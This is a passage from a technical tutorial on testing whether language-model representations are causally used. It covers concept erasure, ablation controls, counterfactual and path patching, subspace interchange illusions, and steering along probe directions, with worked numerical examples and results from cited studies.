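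The standard controls don't detect this error. In a state of thousands of numbers, a random direction barely overlaps with d, so removing it doesn't change the reply length. If the experimenter supplies the true length and trains the later layers to use it, the replies recover, so the selectivity control also passes. LEACE has the same problem, because its guarantee requires that no number in the state, including the value along d, stay correlated with length.

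Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that a probe can pick up correlated features even when it gains no accuracy from them. A probe trained to keep the classes as far apart as possible will use a correlated feature if that widens the gap. They also tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use the attribute being removed. In one dataset, the task was to detect number words and the attribute was sentence length. Removing length should have had no effect, but accuracy eventually fell to 50%, which is chance, and it fell faster the more closely length and number words were correlated. Stopping early did not solve the problem, because at one level of correlation the classifier depended on length more when accuracy began to drop than it had before the removal.

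The experimenter can fix this by fitting the eraser on prompts where difficulty and length are unrelated. Instructions such as "answer in one word" and "explain every step" produce short replies to hard questions and long replies to easy ones, so the experimenter can select prompts that give easy and hard questions the same spread of reply lengths. In those prompts, r still correlates with length but d does not, so the eraser removes only r. Applying this eraser to ordinary prompts does not change the reply lengths, which shows that the model does not use r.

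*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) describes SPLINCE, a variant of LEACE that removes one attribute while preserving the state's covariance with another, which here would be difficulty. SPLINCE cannot help when the two attributes always vary together, and neither repair protects against a cause of length that nobody measured. Kumar and colleagues also recommend testing the eraser on a model known not to use the attribute, because a change in that model's behaviour would show that the eraser is faulty.

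In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models on a reasoning task in which every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help. A probe still recovered tense from one of these models with 82.8% accuracy, compared with 82.9% for a model trained on mixed tenses. They conclude that a model that keeps its accuracy when a property is suppressed does not need that property, but that a loss of accuracy doesn't show that the property mattered. Even unchanged accuracy shows only that the model can do without what was removed, since it may hold a second copy of the property.

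### Traces that a linear eraser misses

Suppose the states contain a number that is 3 or −3 before long replies and 0 before short ones. If 3 and −3 are equally common, both averages are 0, so LEACE removes nothing. But an MLP in the next layer can easily distinguish 0 from 3 and −3. If reply lengths don't change after erasure, the model may be using information stored this way.

An experimenter can check for nonlinear traces of the attribute by training a nonlinear probe on the erased states. If the probe can still predict the attribute, unchanged behaviour is not evidence that the model ignores it. *Shielded Representations* (2023) uses neural-network classifiers for the removal itself. Belrose and colleagues doubt that any method can remove all nonlinear traces and leave everything else intact, unless the experimenter knows in detail how the data were generated. Resampling the whole state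 removes every trace, along with everything else. If the lengths still don't change, nothing in that state was necessary for them.

If a probe scores below chance after a removal, the activations still contain the information. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) trained models to suppress the difference between passages they had memorised and paraphrases they had not. Probes then got almost every label wrong, so reversing their answers would have made them nearly perfect. The paper therefore reports the higher of the accuracy and one minus the accuracy, and compares it with the same score for shuffled labels. In one set-up, which took the best score over several layers, shuffled labels scored above 0.929 in 5% of cases, so even a high score can be noise.

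### Later layers and positions

Removal at one layer may have no effect because later layers can recompute the attribute. When Elazar and colleagues removed the coarse part of speech from any of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. Removing it from a layer in the second half of the network lowered accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

The obvious response is to erase the information at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues do in sequence. They fit an eraser for the first layer, run the erased states through the next layer, and fit the next eraser on the result. Fitting all the erasers on the intact model would not work as well, because each erasure changes the states that later layers receive.

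Choosing the token positions at which to erase is harder. If a prompt asks for a long essay and the experimenter erases length only at the last prompt token, the model can still attend to the word "essay" at every later step. Erasing length at all positions prevents this, but it may also erase the meaning of "essay", which is much like editing the prompt. A change in response length would then show only that the model uses length information somewhere. To test whether the model relies on the state at the end of the prompt, the experimenter has to erase length only there, at every layer. If response length doesn't change, the model may have used information from earlier prompt tokens instead.

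The layer where a probe is most accurate can be the wrong place to erase. Probes found the part of speech in all of BERT's layers with over 80% accuracy, but removing it did the most harm in layer 11 of 12. Belrose and colleagues also found the most harm at that layer when they used LEACE. An example closer to response plans comes from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), in which a model had to write sentences of a set number of words. The length information at one prompt token stopped mattering after layer 18. A probe might still read it from that token at layer 25, but erasing it there would do nothing. Erasing at each layer in turn avoids this mistake.

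### Damage that looks like necessity

Behaviour can also change because the later layers receive states unlike any they met in training. One cause is rescaling. Before a model turns its last state into token probabilities, it rescales the state to a standard length. *Centered Ablation* (2026) derives how much the zero version of direction removal shortens the state:

|h′|² = |h|²(1 − κ²)

Here κ is the cosine of the angle between h and u. With κ = 0.6, the state shrinks to 0.8 of its length, and rescaling multiplies what remains by 1.25. At the last layer, this factor does not change which token is most likely, but it makes the probabilities more extreme, which can change a sampled reply. Subtracting only the deviation from the mean usually shortens the state less.

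Random directions are a weak control for such damage, because each usually carries very little of the variation between states. When Belrose and colleagues erased the part of speech from every layer of Pythia-6.9B, the model's loss rose from 0.64 to 3.57 bits per byte, while erasing random directions raised it only to 0.66. Some of the larger rise must be damage that the random control missed, because losing the part of speech cannot by itself make a model worse than guessing from token frequencies alone, which would give a loss of 2.66. Belrose and colleagues take results like this as strong evidence that models rely on part of speech. Their LLaMA-7B result is better evidence for this, because the loss rose from 0.69 to only 1.73, well below the frequency baseline of 2.90.

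A stricter control than removing a random direction is to remove a non-random one that should not affect the behaviour. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) looks for a direction that makes models abandon correct answers. As a control, it also removes a direction that had failed its validity check. If removing this second direction also changed the behaviour, the intervention would be disturbing the model in some general way. For length, an experimenter could remove a direction for another attribute, such as formality, that carries as much variation as the length direction.

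It also helps to measure something that the removal should leave unchanged. In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a state down into many features with only a few active at once, to find and remove features that respond to grammatical errors. In GPT-2, removing the features for subject-verb agreement errors raised the log-probability of the faulty sentences by 0.26, while removing random features lowered it by 0.02. But removing the error features also raised the log-probability of the correct sentences by 0.23, so most of the effect was not specific to errors. Across 13 kinds of grammatical rule and six models, only one rule in one model passed all their tests with statistical significance.

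### Two studies of bracket sequences

Small networks trained on bracket sequences are good test cases because researchers know exactly what each prediction requires. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer models on nested sequences such as ([{}]) with 20 or more kinds of bracket. To choose the right closing bracket, a model has to find the most recent opening bracket that hasn't been closed.

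Probes on the last layer's output could partly recover how deeply each bracket was nested (correlation 0.67) and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure (0.35). Removing the depth directions did not reduce accuracy in the harder versions of the task. Removing the eight main distance directions lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 1.5 points, while removing eight random directions lowered it by 48.5. Blocking the attention link between a closing bracket and its partner lowered accuracy by 97 points.

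Distance is a poor example of decodable information, because the probe's predictions had larger squared errors than a constant guess. The null result is also limited by where the information was removed. The probes read the last layer's output, and by then attention has already found the matching bracket, so removing directions there can't show whether attention uses them. In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues removed eight of the probe's directions from the queries and keys that attention uses. Attention to the correct bracket fell by 0.78, from nearly 1, which shows that attention does use these directions.

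*Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (Singh, 2026) found that a one-layer model needed information about nesting depth to list every bracket that could come next in several interleaved sequences. Removing the main depth direction reduced the share of sequences with no errors to almost zero, while removing random directions had no effect.

The two results are compatible. In Singh's task, a closing bracket is allowed only if an opening bracket of the same kind is still unclosed, so the answer depends directly on depth. Sharma and colleagues measured whether the model chose the right kind of bracket, which depth does not determine. Singh also ran only the model's final step on the altered states, so the result shows that the model uses depth to predict the next bracket but does not show whether it plans further ahead.

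### Removal tests on whole replies

Researchers have steered and patched representations of reply length, but no published test appears to have erased one. The closest removal tests concern other properties of a reply.

Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, removed the direction that separates Chinese from English, using the mean-centred formula at one layer at a time. In Qwen 3.5-2B, removing it in the early and middle layers left the share of Chinese characters at its usual 0.89. Removing it at the last of the 24 layers reduced the share to 0.18, as the model switched mostly to English. Steering at that layer also made the model repeat itself, so the removal may have damaged the model. Even if it didn't, the result shows only that the model uses the direction to choose each token's language, not that it plans the whole reply, because a state after the last layer affects the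 reply only through the next token. The lack of effect in earlier layers isn't evidence against a plan, because later layers could have restored the information.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) avoids that problem by removing a direction at all 80 layers of a model. The direction came from layer 40 and was linked to derailed replies. The paper fits the direction on one half of its prompts and tests it on the other, then swaps the halves. Derailed replies fell from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one test and from 23 to 5 in the other. Removing a random direction instead left 19 and 23 derailed replies. The directions from the two halves were also very similar (cosine 0.82), so the result does not depend on a few odd prompts. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to derailing. It probably affects other things too, because removing it changed the wording of every reply, including those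 that had not derailed.

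## Swapping states between runs: counterfactual patching

Counterfactual patching replaces a hidden state in one run with the corresponding state from a run that leads to a different outcome. If the state at the end of a prompt makes a model write a story about a fox, pasting in the state from a prompt that leads to a shark story should make it write about a shark instead. Ablation doesn't allow such a specific prediction, since damage to the model may remove the fox but is unlikely to put a shark in its place.

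### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, set out the standard procedure. Adapted to whole replies, it goes as follows:

1. Choose two prompts that lead to different outcomes but otherwise differ as little as possible. One is the recipient, x, and the other is the donor, x′.
2. Run the model on the donor prompt and save its hidden states.
3. Run the model on the recipient prompt, but overwrite the state at one layer and position with the donor's state from the same place.
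4. Let the model compute the remaining layers and write its reply.
5. Record whether the reply has the donor's attribute and, separately, whether its attribute has changed at all.
6. Repeat this for many pairs of prompts, and for every layer and position of interest.

The choice of prompts determines what the test can find. Heimersheim and Nanda use the example of "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Swapping states between these prompts can locate the parts of the model that deal with the person, but not the parts that make the answer a country, because both answers are countries. To study response length, an experimenter might pair "Explain tides in two sentences" with "Explain tides in nine sentences", which also keeps the token positions aligned. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) recommends replacing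 tokens in this way and reports tentative evidence that some other ways of altering a prompt make the model behave abnormally.

The two rates in step 5 need different baselines. A model that samples its tokens will sometimes change its answer without any patch, so the baseline for the change rate is how often the answer changes across repeated unpatched runs. The baseline for the donor-match rate depends on the number of possible outcomes. If there are four animals, and a patch only makes the model pick evenly among the other three, a third of the changed stories will match the donor by chance.

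### Why a late swap proves little

Swapping in the donor's full state after the last layer gives the next token the donor's probabilities even in a model that never plans ahead, so the result isn't evidence of a plan. Swaps a few layers earlier have nearly the same problem because, as Heimersheim and Nanda point out, a component patched at layer N already reflects the donor run's computation in all earlier layers. Swapping the full state just before the model writes "fox" therefore shows only that the model has computed its next word by the time it writes it. The same is true of a swap just before a model names one of several candidate answers.

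Swapping states in the first layers at a prompt word is also uninformative, because it amounts to editing the prompt. To test for a plan, the experimenter has to make the swap well before the word the model may have planned, at a position that doesn't contain the relevant instruction, and exclude the first new token from the scoring.

As with ablation, probe accuracy doesn't reliably show where to patch. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) compares probing with patching in image models that count objects. In the middle layers, swapping the states at the objects' positions strongly affected the count, although probes could barely decode the count from those states. In the final layer, probes decoded the count accurately from the same positions, but swapping the states had no effect.

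### Controls

A successful swap needs at least four comparisons:

- **Identity patch:** paste the recipient's own state back in. With greedy decoding, the reply should stay exactly the same, and any difference points to a bug.
- **Same-attribute donor:** use a different prompt that leads to the same outcome, such as another fox story. The wording may change, but the fox should stay. If it often disappears, the swap is disrupting something other than the choice of animal.
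- **Random position:** make the swap at a position that should not matter. If the reply still takes on the donor's attribute, the effect is not specific to the proposed site.
- **Norm-matched noise:** move the state as far as the swap does, but in a random direction. With h for the recipient's state, h_d for the donor's and g for a random vector, the altered state is h + |h_d − h| g/|g|. This shows how much a disturbance of that size does by itself.

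The same-attribute donor is the strictest of these controls because, like the swap, it inserts a real state from another prompt. Noise creates a state that the model would never produce, so it may cause more damage than the swap, or much less if the random direction has little effect on later layers.

### How much of the effect passes through the state

When the attribute is a number, a patched reply will rarely match the donor's exactly. A better measure is how far the patch moves the reply towards it:

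mediated share = (Y(x with h from x′) − Y(x)) / (Y(x′) − Y(x))

Suppose changing the prompt from x to x′ raises the average reply length from 200 tokens to 300, and patching the state alone raises it to 230. Then 30% of the effect (30 of the 100 extra tokens) passes through the patched state. The other 70 tokens require changes elsewhere, for example at the words of the instruction, which later positions can attend to directly.

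Because lengths vary between samples, the experimenter should average the lengths of many replies before dividing. The ratio becomes unstable when the two prompts produce replies of nearly equal length. It is negative if the patch moves the length in the wrong direction, and it exceeds 1 if the patch overshoots.

Swapping in the opposite direction may give another answer. Suppose pasting the short prompt's state into the long prompt's run lowers the average from 300 tokens to 250. By that measure, the state accounts for 50% of the effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two measurements differ by an interaction term. In this example it is

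300 − 230 − 250 + 200 = 20 tokens

Of the full effect of 100 tokens, 30 come through the state alone, 50 come through other routes alone, and 20 appear only when the state and the rest of the run both come from the long prompt. Reporting the results of patching in only one direction hides this split.

The interaction tends to be small when the prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads in several models by the effect of patching them in each direction, then compared the rankings. The rankings were nearly identical (correlation 0.996) for GPT-2 small on a grammar task where the prompts differed in one word. The correlation was 0.15 for GPT-2 medium on a task with names, where the prompts were less similar.

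The shares for different states also don't have to add up to 100%. If a model writes a long reply only when two states both indicate one, swapping either state alone does nothing, while swapping both produces the full effect. If either state is enough, each has a share of 100%. Some models also have backup components that take over when the usual ones fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backups restored about 70% of what the disrupted component had contributed. A low share for one state is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use the information in that state.

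### Animals in stories

Hanna and Ameisen used patching to test Dong and colleagues' claim that models choose a story's animal while reading the prompt. For each of 1,000 children's stories, they gave each model the first sentence and asked it to add one introducing a new animal. They decoded greedily and kept only the stories with one of the four most common animals, which usually left at least 600.

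A probe with 64 hidden units then predicted the animal from the state at the last prompt token. They scored it by macro F1, which is averaged over the animals and has a maximum of 1. For "fox", F1 combines the share of stories labelled "fox" that have a fox with the share of fox stories that get that label. With the chat version of Llama-3 8B, which Dong and colleagues had also studied, the probe scored 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer except the first. Scores were close to 0.6 for the Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters, and below 0.5 for the others.

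For the causal test, Hanna and Ameisen paired each prompt with a random one that had led to a different animal. At every layer, they replaced the state at the last prompt token with the state from the paired prompt, which also replaces everything that later positions can read from that token. They ran the test on all the probed models except the largest Qwen3, which their software did not support.

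In every model, the patched story contained the donor's animal in less than 10% of cases, and the animal changed at all in less than 30%. The intervention worked best on Llama-3 8B.

Even these low rates may overstate the effect of a plan. The swap forces the model to begin with the donor's first token, and a different opening can by itself change the animal. An experimenter could measure this effect by forcing the donor's first token without patching. The donor-match rate is also close to what chance could produce. If the animal changed in 30% of stories, and the model picked evenly among the other three animals, 10% of stories would match the donor.

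Perhaps the model doesn't use the information at the last token and chooses the animal only when it has to name one. The probe would then be picking up clues in the story's first sentence, such as its setting. The continuations fit this explanation. In one, the words before "fox" describe the animal as small and curious, which would suit many other animals. Hanna and Ameisen therefore doubt that the model planned the animal, although a plan could exist without affecting those words.

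The other reading is that the model chose in advance, but other positions also hold copies of the choice. Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that if several features determine the animal, an experimenter would have to change all of them to get a strong effect. Copies of the original choice at many other positions might outweigh the donor's state at one. The rest of the prompt also describes the recipient's story, which the donor's animal may not fit.

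Swapping the states at more tokens could help decide between these readings. The request for a new animal comes after the story's first sentence and is the same in every prompt, so an experimenter could swap the states at all of the request's tokens without changing those at the story's words. If the donor's animal then appeared, copies at the request's earlier tokens would explain why swapping only the last token's state had failed. If the original animal remained, the model would have to be getting it from the story's first sentence.

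On both readings, the state at the last token does not control the animal. It was rarely enough to produce the donor's animal, and in over 70% of cases the original animal appeared without it. Successful probing at this position therefore does not show that the model holds a plan there, though a plan could still be spread over the whole prompt.

### Rhymes at the line break

Ma and Rui found a case where the swap works. They asked models to complete rhyming couplets and looked at two positions, the last word of the first line (the "cue word") and the line break after it. For the probes, they took 1,200 couplets written by another model, removed the second lines, and had each model under study write its own. They used 1,000 of the couplets to train linear probes to predict the last word of the model's second line, which came about eight tokens after the line break on average.

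In the largest model of each family (Qwen3-32B, Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.1-70B), probes at the line break were clearly more accurate than probes at the first token of the new line. The largest accuracy gap at any layer grew from 0.11 in the smallest Gemma model to 0.38 in the largest. For Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters, the intervals for the gap included zero.

Ma and Rui ran the patching test on pairs of prompts whose first lines differed only in the cue word, such as "fright" and "fear". They swapped the state at one layer and position, sampled 20 completions per pair, and counted how many rhymed with the donor's cue word. The words in each pair have similar meanings, so a change of topic is unlikely to explain a change of rhyme.

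In Gemma-3-27B, swapping the state at the cue word worked well in the early layers, but its effect fell sharply around layer 30. Swapping at the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it redirected the rhyme in 63% of completions (95% interval 48% to 78%). In the largest Qwen and Llama models, swaps at the cue word worked at every layer, while swaps at the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

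The figure of 0.63 is slightly inflated because it comes from the best layer. Ma and Rui also swapped all layers at once, so they didn't have to choose one. The table shows the percentage of completions that then rhymed with the donor's cue word.

| Model | Swap at the cue word (%) | Swap at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |
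| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |

The two figures for Gemma-3-27B add up to more than 100% because they partly measure the same route. Changing the cue word's state at every layer also changes what the model copies from there to the line break.

As controls, Ma and Rui pasted in a vector of zeros or a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. These produced the donor's rhyme at most occasionally. They ran these controls at the cue word, not at the line break, where the main finding lies. But in Gemma-3-27B, swapping the state at the comma between those two positions had almost no effect, which helps check that the position of the swap matters. They also repeated the main comparison by steering with average differences between rhyme groups, and the same model stood out.

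Ma and Rui acknowledge that the line-break state might affect the rhyme only when it is replaced with one from another run. The layer-by-layer results make this less likely. If later positions normally got the rhyme from the cue word in the upper layers, swapping the cue word's state there should still change the rhyme, as it does in Qwen and Llama. In Gemma-3-27B, that swap stops changing the rhyme just as swapping the line-break state starts to change it.

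### Tracing the route with path patching

An ordinary patch affects every later part of the model that uses the altered state. Path patching restricts the patch's effect to a chosen route. If component A affects the output, path patching can show whether the effect is direct or passes through component B.

Ma and Rui used patching to find how information about the rhyme reaches the line break in Gemma-3-27B. Patching one attention head at a time had no measurable effect. They then ranked the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how strongly each attends from the line break to the cue word. The top three, one in layer 30 and two in layer 28, put at least 95% of their attention on the cue word. Replacing the outputs of up to three heads at the line break had almost no effect, but replacing those of the top five raised the rate of donor rhymes to 46%. That is about three-quarters of the effect of swapping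 the full state at the best layer.

These five outputs could still contain other differences between the two runs. To isolate the route from the cue word, Ma and Rui worked in two stages:

1. They ran the original prompt with the donor's state only at the cue word, and saved what each selected head then wrote to the line break.
2. They ran the unmodified prompt again and inserted only those saved outputs at the line break.

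In the second run, the cue word keeps its original state, which later positions can still read. Even so, 57% of the completions rhymed with the donor's word, which is 90% of the effect of the full swap. Random heads and heads chosen for their attention to the comma had no effect, and neither did replacing the outputs of MLP layers. Adding more heads lowered the rate to 47% with ten heads and 32% with fifteen.

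All these patching rates come from five pairs of cue words. With 20 completions per pair there are 100 in total, but they are not independent tests, because some pairs are easier to redirect than others. At layer 33, the rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.40 to 0.90. Ma and Rui allow for this by resampling whole pairs when they calculate the interval for each layer, but five pairs give only 126 distinct resamples, so the interval is rough. The difference between 67% and nearly zero is large enough to be convincing despite this uncertainty. The claims that five is the right number of heads and that they account for 90% of the effect are much less certain, and the interval for the 90% extends past 100%.

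### Swapping only part of a state

A full-state swap moves everything the state contains, including the topic, the style and the next word. To find out which part matters, an experimenter can swap only the component along one direction. With v as a vector of length 1 in that direction, the new state is

h + (v·h_d − v·h)v

This replaces the state's value along v with the donor's and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged. The direction may come from a probe or be trained. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction so that swapping along it produces the donor's behaviour as often as possible, without changing the model's weights.

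A full-state swap inserts a state that the model produced, but a partial swap can create one that it never would. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with states that fill a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the circle's edge, but taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle. Grant and colleagues call such a departure harmless if the later computation ignores it and pernicious if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs never use.

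Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, had already described a case of this and called it an interpretability illusion. Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden numbers:

x → (x, 0, x) → 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The third number carries the signal from the input to the output. The first varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second is dormant, meaning it could affect the output but is always zero.

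If the recipient has x = 1 and the donor has x = 5, their hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ adds (2, 2, 0) to the recipient's state, which gives (3, 2, 1) and an output of 2·2 + 1 = 5. This matches the donor's output, although h₃, which normally carries the signal, hasn't changed. The swap turned the difference in h₁, which is disconnected from the output, into activity in h₂, which is normally dormant.

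Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the name that appears only once. They trained two directions, one inside an MLP layer and one in the hidden state, each to make the model treat the two names as if their order were reversed. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name disappeared after each swap. At 100%, the model has no preference on average, and above 100% it prefers the wrong name.

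| What they swapped | Preference lost (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction in the MLP layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Everything in the MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Trained direction in the hidden state | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| The full hidden state | 123.6 | 54.8 |

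Swapping the whole MLP layer slightly strengthened the right answer, so it is odd that one direction inside the layer carries the signal for the wrong one. Most of that direction's effect also depended on a part of it that cannot reach the layer's output. The layer has 3,072 internal numbers and writes its result into a state of 768, so at least 2,304 of its dimensions have no effect on that state, which leaves plenty of room for directions like this one. The team even found a working direction after replacing the layer's weights with random ones. They recommend searching the hidden state instead, because everything computed so far at a position passes through it. They also recommend checking any direction by other means.

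### The dispute over the illusion

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion". They accept that such directions will be common, but think they reflect how networks distribute information.

Their main technical objection is that the test for an illusion also classifies good explanations as illusory. In the three-number network, the obviously correct direction is h₃. It splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a connected part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, but using only the connected part changes it from 1 to 1.8, so by this test the correct direction looks illusory.

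That result depends on leaving the connected part at its reduced length. If the experimenter rescales it to length 1, as the original code does, the output becomes 5 again. According to the reply, rescaling should make the apparent illusion larger, but here it makes it smaller. But the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ has the same connected part after rescaling, so it also gives 5. Without rescaling, that direction gives 2.6 and looks less illusory than the correct one. Either way, the test cannot identify the correct direction in this network. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that the distinction between the two directions is artificial here, because rotating the coordinates swaps their roles.

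Wu and colleagues also question the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they read as a null result. A loss of preference can look large when little has changed. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the preference is gone but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection in their own paper by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that consistently removes half the preference matters even if it cannot flip the answer alone.

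Makelov and colleagues found larger effects in a second experiment, on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower. But they trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. As the reply points out, such a direction may have been trained only to return the donor's answer, and would probably not work on any other fact.

Neither paper used a model whose true mechanism was known. Liu and Chen (2026) built such models in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. These pathways stay inactive on all the test prompts but can respond to an altered state. Switching them off shows which successful swaps depended on them.

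On a task where the model chose between "he" and "she", DAS reliably found the planted pathways. When a pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range, it accounted for 81% to 100% of the successful swaps, depending on the model and the type of pathway. Checking whether the altered state looked normal didn't separate these swaps from genuine successes, because swaps that worked through a planted pathway tended to lie closer to the model's natural states.

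Liu and Chen then looked for the same problem in unmodified models. They forced later neurons to stay within the range seen in ordinary runs and measured how much of each swap's effect disappeared. None of the successful full-state swaps relied heavily on activity outside that range, and at most 0.8% of the swaps along trained or average-difference directions did. The exception was a search in Qwen2.5-7B that had to avoid the most obvious directions, where 49 of the 154 successes on a grammar task relied on activity outside the range.

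These results suggest that the illusion is rare in standard swaps, but the check misses most false successes in which each neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual. In the models with planted pathways, it detected at most 2.6% of these, compared with 80% to 94% of those in which individual neurons left their normal range.

A representation counts as a response plan only if the model uses it on ordinary prompts, so a direction that works only by activating a dormant pathway would not count. Starting with a full-state swap at an early enough position, and narrowing it only after that works, is safer. If a trained direction changes the reply but swapping the whole component that contains it does not, as in GPT-2's MLP layer, a dormant pathway is a serious possibility.

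## Steering along a probe direction, and why it can fail

Patching needs a donor run for every outcome an experimenter wants to produce. Steering adds one fixed vector to the hidden states of any prompt:

h′ = h + αu

The unit vector u gives the direction of the push, and α gives its strength. If the model uses u to set the length of its reply, a positive α should make replies longer and a negative α should make them shorter. The obvious choice for u is the weight vector of a probe that predicts the attribute, but steering along it can fail even when the model does use the attribute.

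### Setting up a push

An experimenter has to choose a layer, the token positions, a strength and a direction. The layer has to come before whatever computation would use the information.

The interpretation of a successful steering experiment depends on the token positions where the experimenter steers. Steering at every generated token can change the response even if the model has no plan. For example, it can put a fox in a story by making the word "fox" more likely wherever it fits, or lengthen a reply by making the model less likely to stop at each step. To test for a plan at the end of the prompt, the experimenter should steer only there.

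The number α means little by itself, because the typical length of a hidden state differs between models. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, give lengths of about 10 for a Llama model, 40 for a Qwen model and 40,000 for a Gemma model, so they set the push as a fraction of the state's length. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, a study of a robot-control model, instead choose the push that gives the probe a particular reading:

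h′ = h + [(target − current reading) / |w|²] w

Suppose a length probe with weights (30, 10, 40) currently predicts 120 tokens. To raise its prediction to 250 by steering along the weights, we add 130/2,600 = 0.05 times the weights, or (1.5, 0.5, 2), to the activations, where 2,600 is the sum of the squared weights. The formula guarantees the new prediction, so to learn about the model we have to check whether the reply gets longer.

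The usual alternatives to steering along the probe's weights are steering along the difference of means or along a directly optimised vector. To optimise the vector, the experimenter freezes the model and adjusts the vector to make the desired output as likely as possible.

### Controls

A failed push is informative only if the steering setup can change the output at all. Kirin (2026) checked this in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* before steering a model that runs the same layers four times for each token. Pushes of zero strength reproduced ordinary generation exactly, while stronger pushes had larger effects, which reached the output and lasted about 32 tokens. Another useful check is to steer an attribute that other work has already steered successfully, such as sentiment, at the same layer and positions.

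As with ablation and patching, the experimenter should also push by the same amount in random directions. This control changes the conclusion of one of Sadeghi and Becker's experiments. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions, allowed "I don't know" as an answer, and took six answers to each question. They then pushed the activations along the average difference between questions with no correct answers and questions with at least one. The random push disturbed unrelated text as much as the targeted one did. The table shows the results for two kinds of wrong answer.

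| Effect of the push | Model | Targeted direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain errors that became "I don't know" (percentage points) | Llama | 44 | 7 |
| | Qwen | 30 | 9 |
| | Gemma | 18 | 1 |
| Errors with a correct answer among the six that became correct (%) | Llama | 11 | 6 |
| | Qwen | 3 | 6 |
| | Gemma | 3 | 9 |

Steering along the targeted direction clearly makes the models abstain. It also corrected some wrong answers, but random pushes corrected about as many, so the corrections don't show that the direction itself helped. These percentages are rough because there were only 33 to 71 such errors per model.

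A random direction is already almost perpendicular to u, so making it exactly perpendicular changes little. A direction r for an unrelated attribute, such as formality, is a more demanding control than a random one. The experimenter removes the part of r that lies along u, which leaves r − (r·u)u, and rescales the result to the length of the original push. If pushing the activations by this vector also makes replies longer, the effect isn't specific to u.

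Two pushes of equal length can disrupt a model by different amounts, so Sadeghi and Becker compare directions using pushes with equal side effects. They measure the side effect as the change in the model's next-token probabilities on 200 unrelated sentences, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. For whole replies, the experimenter also needs to measure fluency, for example by the average log-probability that the unsteered model assigns to the steered text, and to count repeated phrases. These checks are needed because a push can lengthen replies without affecting any plan, by making the model repeat one sentence until it reaches the token limit.

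### Why a good reading direction can steer badly

A linear discriminant is a probe that separates the averages of two classes as far as possible relative to the spread within each class. Its weights are

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average states of the two classes, and Σ is the covariance within a class. If the numbers in the state vary independently, the formula divides each number's difference in means by its variance. A number that varies little within each class therefore gets a large weight, whether or not the model uses it. Logistic regression, a common way to train probes, finds the same direction if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance and there is enough data.

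Suppose a state consists of two numbers, c and d. Later layers produce a long reply if c is above zero and a short one if it is below. They ignore d, which is an unused copy of the same information. Both numbers average −1 before short replies and +1 before long ones, but c has a noise variance of 1 and d has a noise variance of only 0.01. The discriminant is then

w ∝ (2/1, 2/0.01) = (2, 200)

Scaled to length 1, the probe direction is about (0.01, 1). Starting from a typical short-reply state, (−1, −1), a step of 4 along this direction leads to (−0.96, 3). The first number, c, which the model uses, has moved by only 0.04, so it is still negative and the reply stays short. The difference of means is (2, 2), or about (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. A step of 4 in that direction raises both numbers by 2.83, to (1.83, 1.83), and the reply becomes long.

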